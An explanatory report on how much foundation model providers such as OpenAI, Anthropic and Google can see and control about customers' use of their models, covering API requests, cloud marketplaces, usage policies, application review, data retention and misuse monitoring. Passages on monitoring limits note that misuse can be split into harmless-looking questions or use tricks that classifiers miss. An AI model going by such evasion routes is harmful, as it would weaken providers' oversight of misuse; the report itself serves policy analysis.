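# What foundation model providers can see and control about how customers use their models

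## Background: who stands between a model and its use

A foundation model is a large AI model that can do many different tasks, from summarising a document to writing software. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few dozen other companies develop such models. A company that develops a model and offers it to others is the model's provider. Far more companies are integrators, which pay for access to another company's model and build it into a product they sell or a process they run. An intermediary often operates between the provider and the integrator. It may be a reseller, a cloud marketplace that offers many providers' models alongside its own computing services, or a router that passes requests from many applications to many models through one interface.

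These roles overlap. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) describes a branching chain in which people reach a model directly from its developer or through a downstream company or distribution platform, and in which one company may fill several roles. OpenAI, for example, is both provider and integrator for ChatGPT and runs the whole product, but when a bank builds a chatbot on an OpenAI model, OpenAI runs only the model.

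That second arrangement separates the company that knows the model best from the people who rely on it. *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (2020) pointed out that "turnkey" access reduces direct contact between provider and customer, which gives the provider fewer chances to oversee use or step in. Outsiders also have trouble mapping the supply chain. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 large model developers and used an automated search to gather over 13,000 public documents, mostly news articles, press releases and company blogs. They found links among about 9,700 organisations. But public documents leave out private deals, and the map is most detailed around the big providers, so it is probably least detailed at the end of the chain, where a hospital or an insurer uses a product built on another company's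 model.

### How a request travels

The end user, the person who uses the finished product, types a question or presses a button, and the integrator's software turns this into a request. The software sends the request through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format in which one program calls another. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference page for the API of its Claude models, lists what a request contains: the name of the model, a cap on the length of the answer, the messages so far and, optionally, a system prompt and a list of tools. The integrator writes the system prompt, which is standing text that gives the model context and instructions, such as a role or a goal. End users often do not know it is there.

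Anthropic's API treats each request as self-contained, so the integrator's software resends the earlier turns of a conversation every time. One request can contain up to 100,000 messages, which need not be a true record of the conversation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, notes that developers (OpenAI's word for its API customers) may include "assistant" replies that the model never wrote.

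A tool is a program that the model can call, such as a database search. In Anthropic's example, the integrator's request describes a function that looks up share prices, and the model responds with a call to that function, giving the ticker symbol of the S&P 500 as the input. The integrator's software then runs the lookup and can send the price back to the model. Anthropic receives the description and any result the integrator sends back, but the lookup happens on the integrator's machines. This matters much more when a function pays a bill than when it reads a price.

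The response contains the model's text, the reason it stopped, and a count of the tokens (pieces of words) that went in and came out. The integrator's software can then show the text to the end user, rewrite it, store it, feed it to another program or throw it away, and the provider cannot see which. OpenAI says that in API applications the assistant cannot determine whether a separate end user exists, or how its messages relate to what that person sees. OpenAI itself also has account records, but they describe whoever pays the bill, who may be several steps removed from the end user.

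The integrator has the widest view of anyone on this path. It knows its own system prompt, the content (prompts and outputs), the tools and their results, the volume of traffic, and what its software does with each answer. The end user sees little beyond the product's screen. A provider that serves the integrator directly receives much of what the integrator knows: account and billing data, volume, system prompt, content, tool definitions, and any tool results that the integrator returns. Some customers have zero data retention, which means the provider does not store content after processing a request, apart from stated exceptions.

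Providers learn little about end users, by design. Anthropic's API has an optional field for a user identifier, which may help Anthropic detect abuse. Anthropic tells integrators to use an opaque code and to leave out names, email addresses and phone numbers. Another optional field holds a profile for requests that an integrator makes on behalf of another party. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* also recommends, but does not require, that integrators send a user identifier, scrambled beforehand. Anthropic's request format has no field for what the answer will be used for or what would happen if it were wrong, though it does have fields for the region where the model should run, the speed of the answer and the effort the model should use.

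A cloud marketplace can also keep a model provider from seeing customers' prompts. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers models from many providers through a service called Bedrock. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that AWS runs each provider's models in separate AWS accounts that the provider cannot enter, so a customer can send a prompt to Claude without Anthropic receiving it. AWS's *Data retention* confirms that Bedrock does not currently share customers' content with model providers, even for the few models where AWS itself keeps content and may review it.

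### Four things a provider might know

A provider might know who its customer is, what content passes through the model, the customer's purpose for the model (the task or decision it serves), and how much the customer depends on it, meaning how much harm or disruption would follow if the model failed or became unavailable. People tend to confuse these four kinds of knowledge.

Suppose a provider's billing records show an account in the name of a small software company. The provider knows who its customer is, but not what the company uses the model for. Even if it can read a request to translate "take two tablets twice a day" into Spanish, the sentence could be for a language exercise, a test of a new app or the label on a bottle of pills. If the company then mentions that it prints labels for pharmacies, the provider knows the purpose. It still doesn't know whether a pharmacist who reads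 Spanish checks each label before it goes out, or whether the pharmacy could serve its customers on a day when the model was down. Those facts concern staffing and routine at a pharmacy the provider has never heard of, and they need not appear in any prompt.

Content is still often good evidence of purpose. A system prompt that opens by describing an assistant for pharmacy labels shows what the model is being used for, as does a tool named "print_label". A provider that can read its customers' requests can therefore guess many of their purposes. A provider that cannot read them has to rely on what it learned before launch. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of system prompts, includes among the "visibility gaps" in the chain the fact that providers develop systems without necessarily knowing all the applications they will end up in.

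A provider can also learn a customer's purpose without seeing any content, by asking. Anthropic does this on Bedrock. According to AWS's *Request access to models*, first-time customers must file a form with their company name, website and industry, whether the users will be inside or outside the company, and a description of the intended use of up to 8,192 characters. The form is a weak source of knowledge. AWS grants access as soon as the customer submits it. One filing covers an account, or a whole organisation if the main account files it, and customers who reach Claude through one of Bedrock's endpoints (the addresses to which software sends requests) do not have to file at all. A company that wrote "summarising documents" in January and lets Claude steer payments by June does not have to report the change. The form also has no field for dependence, though a conscientious customer could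 mention it in the description.

### Three kinds of control

Knowing about a use and being able to stop it are separate matters, and a provider has roughly three ways to do the second.

Providers control how customers use their models partly through contracts. They publish usage policies, which set out what customers may use a model for, and attach licence terms to access. According to AWS, a Bedrock customer accepts the licence of another company's model by calling it for the first time. A contract covers uses that the provider cannot see, but the provider can act on a breach only after somebody notices it. Much of what providers say about careful use is advice rather than a contract term. OpenAI recommends that a human review outputs before anyone uses them, and calls this especially critical in high-stakes domains, but the integrator decides whether to do it.

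Technical measures work on the traffic itself. The model may refuse a request, a classifier (an automated system that labels content, for example as likely misuse) may stop it, or a rate limit may cap how many requests a customer can send in a given time. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced graduated measures. OpenAI sorts requests by risk, and an organisation that repeatedly scores high gets errors and a warning email. If the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. OpenAI can also delay an answer while it runs more checks, or block a single end user if the integrator has sent identifiers. For its specialised cybersecurity models, OpenAI warns that it may suspend a whole organisation that sends no identifiers, where otherwise it might suspend only the user concerned. One person's misuse could then interrupt a service that many others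 rely on.

These measures are good at catching content that looks dangerous, such as a request for help with a pathogen, but bad at catching content that is risky only because of how it is used. For example, a letter refusing an insurance claim reads like ordinary office prose, and a classifier given only the letter cannot detect whether a person checked the decision.

Finally, the provider can control supply by withdrawing or changing a model. Anthropic lists November 30, 2026 as the end-of-life date for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and tells customers to move to a newer model. The provider can do this without knowing how anyone uses the model, and it affects trivial and critical uses alike. The cost of moving varies, and *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), an analysis of roles in AI supply chains, notes that applications developed around one model's quirks can be expensive to move.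 The provider needs less information to use this control than any other, but has the most difficulty foreseeing its effects.

### An insurer and its claims tool

A hypothetical home insurer buys a claims tool from a software vendor. The tool reads the repair estimates and the policyholder's account of the damage, then recommends that the insurer pay, investigate or refuse the claim. It produces the recommendation by calling a model through a cloud marketplace, using the vendor's account. The vendor is the integrator, and the insurer's claims adjuster is the end user.

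Similar products are already on sale. AWS lists a Bedrock-based system that uses 47 specialised AI agents (programs in which a model carries out a series of steps) to handle homeowners' claims from the first report of a loss to settlement. AIM Research's *Verisk Launches Generative AI Tool to Revolutionize Insurance Claims Processing* describes another, Discovery Navigator, which uses Bedrock to summarise medical records for claims handlers. Its maker, the insurance data company Verisk, says the tool's generative AI features are live. Guidewire, which makes insurance software, promises in its blog post *Accelerating AI Adoption in Insurance* that such features "activate inside critical workflows", including how adjusters triage claims. All of this is marketing, and it shows what insurers can buy but not how many depend on it.

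In the hypothetical case, knowledge thins out quickly along the path:

| Party | Who the customer is | Content | Purpose | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | Knows the vendor, perhaps not which model the tool calls | Sees claims and recommendations, not the system prompt | Knows it | Knows it, or can find out |
| Vendor | Knows the insurer | Sees what passes through its tool | Knows what it designed the tool to do | Knows only what the insurer mentions |
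| Cloud marketplace | Knows the vendor | Carries it, and for some models keeps and may review it | Has the vendor's description, if the vendor filed one | Does not know |
| Provider | Knows the vendor at most | Does not receive it | Knows the vendor's description at most | Does not know |

The policyholder, who has the most to lose from a bad recommendation, is not in the table because policyholders never use the tool. If the vendor called the provider directly, the provider would receive the claim, quite possibly with the insurer's name in it, and could work out what the tool was for. It still could not tell whether the adjuster reads the recommendations or just clicks "accept".

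*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) states the general rule that each party can usually see and control only what it manages directly. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) says that knowledge of risks does not travel down the chain, most likely because of commercial confidentiality, and that some risks arise only from the way different companies' technologies interact. For example, a new version of the model might word its doubts about a claim more firmly than the old one did, and the vendor's tool might turn firm doubts into automatic refusals. The provider tested the model and the vendor tested the tool, perhaps with the old version, but the fault first appears in the insurer's refused claims.

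If the provider later discovers that the new version misreads repair estimates, it can publish a notice and hope that the vendor reads it and passes it on. It cannot warn the insurer because it does not know that an insurer is involved. For the same reason, it cannot keep the old version running until the storm season ends, or withhold its model from this tool on the grounds that the model should not judge claims without a human check.

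## From approving each application to general usage policies, 2020–2026

In 2020, the vendor of the insurer's claims tool would have had to describe it to OpenAI before launching it on an OpenAI model. OpenAI approved applications one at a time until late 2022. Since then, it has relied mainly on published rules and monitoring, as Anthropic and Google do.

### OpenAI's pre-launch review

In June 2020, OpenAI opened its API as a private beta with access to GPT-3, a model that continued whatever text it received. Developers first had to join a waitlist. *How we got access to GPT-3 in 5 days*, by the start-up Flowrite, describes a fairly simple form that asked almost only about the intended use.

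The first application got a developer a key for experiments, but launching a product required a second. In its launch post, updated that September, OpenAI listed what its reviewers wanted to know: whether OpenAI supported this kind of use, how open-ended and risky the application was, how the developer would deal with misuse, and who the end users were. According to Packt's *Exploring GPT-3*, a guide for programmers, developers also supplied a link to their LinkedIn profile, a video demonstration and their plans for growth.

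Very small products needed approval too. Packt's *Going live*, a section of the same guide, explains that OpenAI counted an application as live once it served more than five people, including colleagues. Developers who launched without approval could immediately lose their API key and permanently lose their account. A user called s1 asked on OpenAI's forum about a server that used GPT-3 to help tag comments with musicians' names but never showed anyone its output. They were told that it still needed a review, which usually took one or two business days. The review therefore covered back-end uses, which are among the hardest for a provider to recognise today.

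The pre-launch review was a light check, though. In another forum thread, *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?*, a developer learned that it was mainly meant to check product safety and that a high-level summary of the system should be enough.

OpenAI refused or cut off applications meant for harassment, deception, radicalisation, spam or astroturfing (faking grassroots support), and those with too few guardrails against misuse by end users. It was especially wary of products that let people generate large amounts of text on any subject. Developers could improve their chances by keeping a human in the loop, filtering outputs, capping their length or limiting the product to one topic. In February 2021 OpenAI clarified that it would not permit generators of tweets or Instagram posts. These grounds for refusal mostly concern abusive or deceptive text. Asking "how risky is the application?"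 might have shown a reviewer how a wrong answer would affect an end user, but none of the published questions was about what would happen if GPT-3 went offline.

### The argument for structured access

OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access to GPT-3 instead of publishing it. The sales would pay for research, most companies could not afford to run so large a model, and OpenAI could respond to misuse, whereas nobody can adjust access to a model that is already public.

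Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, generalized the third reason. A developer that lets people use its software remotely, on the developer's own servers, keeps control that it would lose by handing out copies, and can withhold dangerous capabilities while still offering safe ones. For this to work, the developer has to restrict how people use the system and stop them from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Shevlane argued that cloud services do both better than software on a customer's own machine.

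The second half of this argument is stronger, because a customer who only sends requests cannot strip out the model's safety training, and the provider can close the account at any time. Restricting use is harder because the provider has to find out how customers use the model, which OpenAI did in early 2022 partly by asking them. Shevlane thought there was much room to develop both the interfaces and the institutions around them.

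### Why the review ended

The review began on a small scale. Nine months after the API's launch, OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* reported just over 300 live applications, though tens of thousands of developers were already building on the platform. OpenAI (2021) dropped the waitlist in November 2021, crediting better safeguards, but continued to review applications before launch.

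Experience also showed that OpenAI's early focus on political disinformation was too narrow. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company reported that it had stopped hundreds of actors from misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had capped the length of outputs to hinder disinformation, but a pilot study found that such caps had little effect on policy violations. Reviewers would have had trouble predicting these problems from application forms, which is a good reason to monitor how customers use the models.

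According to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), on October 25, 2022 OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval after submitting an application, as long as they complied with its policies. On November 9 it stopped requiring them to register applications and said it would look for violations using both automated and manual methods. In *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* the following March, OpenAI listed the end of application review among changes made in response to customers' feedback and said that better automated monitoring had "unlocked" it. Engadget's *OpenAI will let developers build ChatGPT into their apps* quotes a further reason, that OpenAI had approved "the overwhelming majority of apps", and quotes OpenAI's Greg Brockman on wanting to become "super friendly to developers".

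A high approval rate is weak evidence that the review achieved nothing, because developers could read the guidelines before they applied, and some presumably changed or dropped a product that would have failed. Monitoring was only a partial substitute for review. It can catch abusive text, probably better than a form can, but it does not show who the end users are or what the developer plans to do with the model's answers. When OpenAI ended the reviews, it kept the controls that Shevlane described but gave up its most direct source of information about when to use them.

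### The current rules on high-stakes uses

OpenAI turned to general rules instead. In February 2023 it merged its use case and content policies, and gave more specific guidance on what it disallowed in industries it considered high-risk.

OpenAI's current policy took effect on November 20, 2026. Customers may not automate "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review", and those areas include medicine, law, credit, insurance, employment and critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) applied the rule to high-stakes "decisions". The newer wording also covers transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect a person's rights, safety or access to essential services, such as an AI agent filing a form or cancelling an insurance policy. OpenAI also bars tools that give people tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately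 involved.

Google has loosened its rule on automated decisions. An older version of its generative AI policy prohibited them in areas such as finance and law. The current version, the *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), prohibits them only when they have a "material detrimental impact on individual rights" and no human supervises them. It gives employment, healthcare, finance, law, housing, insurance and social welfare as examples.

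Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is far more detailed. The latest revision took effect on November 12, 2026, and Anthropic explained in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) that Claude had taken on longer and more independent work over the past year. The policy lists 11 high-risk areas, including medical and legal advice, credit, insurance and employment. In each area, a qualified person with the authority to change the model's recommendation must "meaningfully review" it before it reaches someone who might rely on it or before anyone carries it out. The reviewer must have the training or experience to judge the output in that field, and a licence where the law requires one. The person who receives the advice, or the person the decision is about, must also be told clearly that AI helped to produce it.

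The exclusions are wide. Customers do not need a reviewer for internal drafting, research or summaries that are not the final recommendation, or when the model only applies a fixed formula. Where the law allows, they also do not need one before acting on some recommendations that wholly favour the individual, such as paying an insurance claim.

Anthropic added conditions for machines that act on Claude's output without human approval and could hurt someone. A qualified person must be able to watch the machine and stop it, and something other than the model must enforce limits on speed, force or dose. The machine must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's services. This is the only condition in the three policies that deals with dependence on the provider's service, and Anthropic has no equivalent for an office that would stop working without Claude.

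None of the three companies bans medical, legal, credit, insurance or employment uses outright. Anthropic does forbid customers to use Claude to make or suggest decisions about whom to investigate, arrest or sentence, while OpenAI allows law enforcement uses that it has approved. OpenAI forbids anyone to predict a person's criminality from personal traits or profiling alone. All three allow for exceptions, and Anthropic can negotiate different restrictions with government customers.

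Critical infrastructure is the least settled area. OpenAI requires human review of high-stakes actions there. Google bans disruption of infrastructure but does not list it as a high-risk domain. Anthropic bans disruption and unauthorised access, and lets customers run industrial equipment under the conditions for machines. But a reminder in the same policy describes the bans more broadly, as covering "actions related to" critical infrastructure. A water company that wants Claude to adjust its pumps may therefore be unsure whether this is banned or allowed under the conditions for machines.

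### Which rules a provider can check

The evidence of a breach is in a different place for each rule:

| Rule | Evidence of a breach | Does the provider receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| No malware and no sexual material involving children (all three) | The text or image itself | Yes, if it receives content |
| No suggestions about whom to arrest (Anthropic) | The system prompt and the case files in the request | Often, if it receives content |
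| No claim that the AI holds professional credentials (OpenAI) | The model's answer, or the product's screen | The answer only |
| Human review of consequential outputs (all three, in different words) | What a person did after the model answered | No |
| Disclosure that AI played a part (Anthropic) | The letter or screen that the person saw | At most a draft, if the model wrote it |
| A supervisor and a safe stop for machines (Anthropic) | Equipment and staffing on site | No |
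| Approval for services that pass on direct access to models (OpenAI) | Who is behind the requests | Not reliably |

Providers sometimes fit their rules to what they can detect. In 2021 OpenAI banned adult content on its API because its system could not reliably tell harmful material from acceptable material. But even a rule about content can depend on facts that don't appear in the traffic. Anthropic lets customers probe a computer system for weaknesses if the system's owner has agreed, but the attack code in a request looks the same with or without that permission.

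Human review leaves little trace in the traffic a provider sees. A system prompt may say "a licensed adjuster checks every answer", but the provider cannot verify this. Occasionally the traffic does show that nobody checked, as when the model calls a vendor's "send_refusal" tool and the tool returns "letter sent" half a second later, too soon for an adjuster to have read the letter. But the vendor could have the tool return "queued" instead, and the provider would not know whether the letter went to an adjuster or straight to a printer. None of the three policies requires customers to keep records of their reviews or send them to the provider.

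The companies' descriptions of enforcement fit this pattern. Google's help page *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* gives examples of what the company's automated systems and human reviewers look for. These include fraud, attempts to get around safety protections, and child sexual abuse material, but not missing human supervision. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), but it can act on a violation only after detecting or hearing about it.

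People outside the provider can check some things that the provider cannot. Anthropic requires consumer chatbots to disclose that they are AI, and anyone who opens one can see whether it does. A customer's employee could report that nobody reviews the outputs. Someone who receives a decision letter can see whether it mentions AI, but Anthropic does not require the letter to name Claude or Anthropic, so the recipient may not know which provider to complain to.

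### The insurer's tool under three policies

Suppose the insurer lets the claims tool pay small claims without an adjuster. Anthropic allows this where the law does, provided the insurer pays in full, because a reduced amount does not count as wholly favourable. Google's rule does not apply, since the payment does not harm the policyholder. OpenAI makes no exception for favourable decisions. Because a payment is a transaction, a human has to review it if it materially affects the policyholder's interests. Whether the insurer is breaking a rule therefore depends on which model the vendor chose, which the insurer may not know.

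All three companies want a human involved in refusals. An adjuster who opens each recommended refusal for two seconds and clicks "accept" would probably not meet Anthropic's requirement for meaningful review by a qualified person. The insurer could more easily argue that this counts as OpenAI's "human review" or Google's "human supervision". But the provider would have the same record if the adjuster had spent twenty minutes on the file.

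Formally, the rules still apply to everyone. Anthropic applies its policy to customers who come through cloud providers and to the end users of products that contain Claude. Intermediaries also pass on conditions. Databricks' *OpenAI high risk use case mitigation requirements* states that customers who use OpenAI models on its data platform are responsible for implementing the requirements, one of which is to keep chat applications to a defined topic. Each company in the chain can pass the duty on to its customers without learning whether anyone fulfills it.

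### What customers still have to disclose

The form that Anthropic requires from most first-time customers on Bedrock is a remnant of the older approach. AWS's *Simplified model access in Amazon Bedrock* describes how AWS stopped requiring customers to enable each model by hand but kept Anthropic's form as the one exception. A customer's description of its intended use can help Anthropic later, for instance when it investigates an account, but it does not delay a launch as OpenAI's review did. In GovCloud, its separate cloud for sensitive US government work, however, AWS notifies customers that access is "granted or denied" based on their answers to the form.

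OpenAI has meanwhile brought back prior approval for a few kinds of customer. National security, intelligence and law enforcement users need it, and so does any company whose service gives third parties direct access to OpenAI's models. Companies that only build a model into an ordinary product don't need approval. OpenAI also grants exceptions to some of its prohibitions after reviewing the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. Each exception covers only that partner and use, under the agreed conditions. OpenAI probably knows what these customers intend to do at least as well as it did under the old review.

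Verified-access programmes serve customers whose legitimate work looks dangerous. Anthropic's classifiers may block some requests about hacking or biology as they arrive. A security firm that tests its clients' systems can apply to the Cyber Verification Program for adjusted safeguards, and the Life Sciences Verification Program covers biology. Each programme has its own eligibility criteria, so Anthropic has more reason to believe that an accepted customer is suitable for that kind of work than it would from an unchecked description on Bedrock. Anthropic may still not know about each project, or how badly a laboratory would suffer if Claude were unavailable for a week.

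Customers apply to these programmes because their requests would otherwise be blocked. The claims tool's requests look like office work and go through, so its vendor has no such reason to apply. Neither programme is meant for such a tool either. A provider can therefore know more about a customer who wants to write an exploit than about one whose software refuses insurance claims.

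## Enterprise privacy terms and cloud marketplaces, 2023 to mid-2026

When OpenAI stopped reviewing applications, it came to rely on detecting misuse in customers' traffic. A provider can check only the traffic it receives, and it can't review past traffic unless it has stored it. From 2023, business customers pushed for terms that limited storage, and many bought access through cloud marketplaces, where the model provider often received no content.

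### What business customers objected to

Companies worried that text they put into prompts, such as a draft contract, would help train a model that their competitors also use. AWS's *Generative AI data protection with Amazon Bedrock* describes this worry as common among organisations that build with generative AI, and warns that a provider's terms and conditions "may not be sufficient assurance". AWS was selling an alternative, but the providers also changed their terms. Since March 1, 2023, OpenAI has not trained its models on data sent through its API unless the customer opts in. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI and zero data retention* makes a similar promise that Google will not train on a customer's data without the customer's permission or instruction.

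A provider that promises not to train on customers' content can still store it and have staff read it. Customers who objected to storage were asking for a bigger concession. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, explains that some customers handle highly confidential data and others conclude they have no right to let Microsoft store their prompts and show them to reviewers. The insurer with the claims tool could be in that position. Its policyholders sent in photographs and repair bills to get a claim paid, and may never have agreed to let an AI company's employee read them. A thief could also steal the stored copies, or a court could order the provider to hand them over.

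Rules about where data may be stored can also reduce how much customer content providers keep. A Japanese bank that wants OpenAI to store its content in Japan must first get approval for one of the arrangements that limit abuse monitoring, so OpenAI would keep less of the bank's content even if the bank only cared about location.

### OpenAI's controls

By default, OpenAI keeps an abuse-monitoring log for almost every feature of its API. The log may contain prompts, responses, and data derived from them, such as classifier outputs. OpenAI keeps it for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI reasonably needs the log to protect its services or other people from harm.

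Customers who want less storage can apply for either of two arrangements, if OpenAI approves them and they accept additional requirements. The milder one, Modified Abuse Monitoring, excludes the customer's content from the log but leaves all of the API's features working. Some of those features still store content for other reasons. For example, OpenAI's main interface for building applications keeps responses for at least 30 days by default so that the integrator's software can retrieve them, which OpenAI calls "application state".

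Zero data retention (ZDR) also excludes content from the log, and it overrides any request to store a response. But it doesn't cover every feature. If a ZDR customer uploads a file or fine-tunes a model (trains it further on the customer's own examples), OpenAI keeps the data until someone deletes it. Customers can also choose different settings for different projects, so a bank might have full logs for one project and none for another.

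Neither arrangement covers suspected images of child sexual abuse. OpenAI scans images and files as they arrive and, if its classifier detects a possible match, keeps the image for a person to review.

In exchange, customers must ensure that their own users follow OpenAI's policies, and must comply with any laws on moderation and reporting. OpenAI thus passes much of the work of finding misuse to customers, who still have the content. Without that content, OpenAI has little way to check whether they do the work.

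### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic's standard retention period is also 30 days. Anthropic's *Data input controls and audit* summarises an early version of its business terms, in which the company promised to delete prompts and outputs within that time. Its *How long do you store my organization’s data* still gave that period for API customers in June 2026. But Anthropic may keep inputs and outputs that its classifiers flag as violations for up to two years, and the classification scores for up to seven.

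Anthropic approves some API customers for zero data retention (ZDR), but its *API and data retention* allows exceptions "where needed to comply with law or combat misuse". Under the misuse exception, Anthropic may keep a flagged session for up to two years even if the customer has ZDR. Anthropic also keeps the results of its safety classifiers for these customers to enforce its usage policy. OpenAI's wording suggests that it does too, since its controls exclude customers' content from the log but do not mention the classifier outputs stored beside it.

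In practice, ZDR deletes the content that a provider's classifiers did not flag. If someone asks Claude for help with a weapon, the provider may keep a record for two years. It keeps no record of the claims tool's letters, which look like office prose, even if nobody at the insurer checks them.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic offers features that ZDR doesn't cover. It stores batches of requests for 29 days and uploaded files until the customer deletes them. If the customer lets Claude run code on Anthropic's machines, Anthropic keeps data from that environment for up to 30 days. ZDR also has to be set up separately for each organisation a customer creates, so Anthropic may still be storing some content from a company that has a ZDR contract.

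Privacy terms can limit a provider's view of critical uses in particular, such as those in hospitals. Organisations that needed to meet HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health information, once had to turn on zero data retention (ZDR) to use Claude's API. Anthropic therefore kept the least content from a group of customers whose mistakes could injure people. By June 2026, it offered them a separate arrangement that relies on encryption, access controls and audit records instead of immediate deletion. Customers who want this arrangement must sign an agreement with Anthropic about handling health information. Anthropic learns from the agreement that a customer works with patients' data, but not whether the customer uses Claude to code invoices or to sort patients by urgency.

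### What a provider can still do under ZDR

If the vendor of the claims tool calls OpenAI directly under ZDR, OpenAI still has the vendor's account and billing details and can measure how much the tool is used. It classes this information as "system data", separate from customer content.

System data also includes what OpenAI calls the "structured output schema", a template that an integrator supplies when it wants answers in a fixed format. The claims tool's template might contain a field called "recommendation" with the permitted values "pay", "investigate" and "refuse", which would reveal the tool's purpose about as well as a system prompt would. Under ZDR, Anthropic stores such templates, including tool definitions, for up to 24 hours to speed up later requests. Reading them for clues about purpose would be a new use.

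Automated checks also keep working, because a classifier can run on a request while the model processes it. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced escalating measures that depend on how often an organisation sends high-risk requests and can end in the organisation losing access. In principle, OpenAI can count these requests from classifier scores and account numbers without keeping any text.

Microsoft describes this kind of monitoring in the most detail. When it approves a customer for modified abuse monitoring, it stops storing prompts for human review, but algorithms, including language models, may still review prompts and responses as the service processes them. If they find signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft can restrict the customer's access. It can also ask the customer to accept human review again, so the customer may have to give up some privacy to keep using the service.

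The law can require a provider to keep content whatever its contract says, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms both allow for this.

### What a provider loses

Microsoft warns that it may detect abuse less accurately without human review. One reason is that classifiers raise false alarms. A reviewer who can read the conversation may see that a question about poisons came from a crime novelist. Without the conversation, the provider has to ask the customer or act on the classifier's score alone.

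A provider also loses much of its ability to link requests over time. People can hide a dangerous project by splitting it into many questions that each look harmless. An investigator can read those questions together in a month of logs, but would see only low scores if the logs were unavailable.

Scores also cover only what the classifier was designed to detect at the time. If Anthropic discovers in May that a new trick evaded its classifiers in late April, it can search its ordinary customers' recent content for the trick, but not its ZDR customers' content, because the classifiers did not flag that content and Anthropic did not keep it.

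The same applies to accidents. A provider that finds a fault in how its model reads repair estimates could, in theory, search 30 days of logs for them and warn the customers who sent them. It could send ZDR customers only a general notice. But providers keep these logs to enforce their policies, and their standard terms do not promise such a search, so ordinary customers may not get one either.

### Codes for end users

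Integrators can restore a little of the lost detail by sending a code for each end user. OpenAI calls this code a safety identifier, and it replaces an older field named "user", according to OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier*. The integrator creates the code by hashing a username or email address, which means running it through a formula that always gives the same output for the same input but is hard to reverse. OpenAI can then tell that two requests came from the same person without learning who that person is.

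The codes mainly help OpenAI block one person instead of a whole organisation. OpenAI cannot currently unblock a single code, so a mistaken block would be hard to undo. Integrators do not have to send the codes, and OpenAI relies on them to stop a blocked person from opening a new account. For visitors who have not logged in, integrators can send a session code, but that code may change on the next visit.

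Identifiers might also give OpenAI some evidence of how much a customer depends on its models. If the claims tool sent 400 different codes every working day, OpenAI could reasonably guess that a large office used it routinely. If the tool then began sending all its claims under one code, software might have taken over from the adjusters, or a programmer might have changed a setting. Neither number would show whether the office could manage for a week without the tool.

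### Amazon Bedrock's closed accounts

Under ZDR, a company receives the content and promises not to retain it, whereas Bedrock kept content from reaching the model provider. AWS barred providers from the accounts where their models ran and kept traffic to and from the models inside its own network. AWS's *Security*, part of its guide for building applications on Bedrock, adds that providers had no access to the service's logs. If a customer fine-tuned a model, the provider could not access the new version. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* likewise stated that its technology for Bedrock and for Google's Vertex AI gave Anthropic no access to customers' instances or content.

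This design attracted customers who did not want to rely on a provider's promises. Securosis, a security research firm, says it was why regulated companies and European organisations chose Bedrock over buying directly from the provider, but gives no figures. If Securosis is right, the customers most likely to run sensitive work had a particular reason to choose the route where the provider saw the least.

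Even AWS kept very little. Bedrock could log every request and response, along with the identity under which the customer's software made the call, but AWS left this logging off by default. A customer that turned it on stored the logs in its own account, where neither AWS nor the model provider could read them. A complete history of the claims tool's work would therefore exist only if the vendor had turned on logging, and only the vendor would have it.

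AWS was responsible for monitoring Bedrock. Under its service terms of May 2026, it could use automated systems to detect harmful content, including possible breaches of a model provider's own rules. It could also report apparent child sexual abuse material to the authorities. Anthropic's usage policy applied to customers' prompts and outputs, but no one at Anthropic or AWS could read them.

The same terms let AWS share information about a customer's use of a model with the model's provider, as long as it did not include the customer's content. The terms didn't list what could be shared, but the wording was broad enough to cover the customer's name, the volume of its requests and classifier metrics, such as how often AWS's systems had flagged it. With that information, Anthropic could notice a customer that triggered many alarms, but for a claims tool that rarely triggered them, it would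 see little more than the customer's name and request volume.

Anthropic did have a contract with these customers. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* lists Anthropic as the seller of the Claude models, and customers who used them agreed to Anthropic's commercial terms. The terms barred Anthropic from training on customers' content. They also required customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify their identity and how they used Claude, and allowed Anthropic to suspend a customer it reasonably believed was breaking the usage policy. Anthropic could therefore ask customers about anything it could not see, but to ask a useful question it first needed a reason to suspect a particular customer, and Bedrock's design hid most of the information that could have given it one.

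Other models on Bedrock had even weaker links to their developers. AWS itself sold Alibaba's Qwen models there, so a customer that used Qwen accepted the model's licence but bought nothing from Alibaba.

AWS also sells a similarly named product, Claude Platform on AWS, that handles customer content in the opposite way. Customers pay through AWS, but AWS transfers their content to Anthropic, which processes it outside AWS under its own terms. An insurer that knew only that its vendor used "Claude through Amazon" could not tell whether Anthropic received its claims data.

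### Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry

On Vertex AI, Google Cloud's platform for AI developers, Google is both the model provider and the cloud company for Gemini, but an intermediary for Claude. Google Cloud managed the Claude service itself and did not share prompts or responses with third parties.

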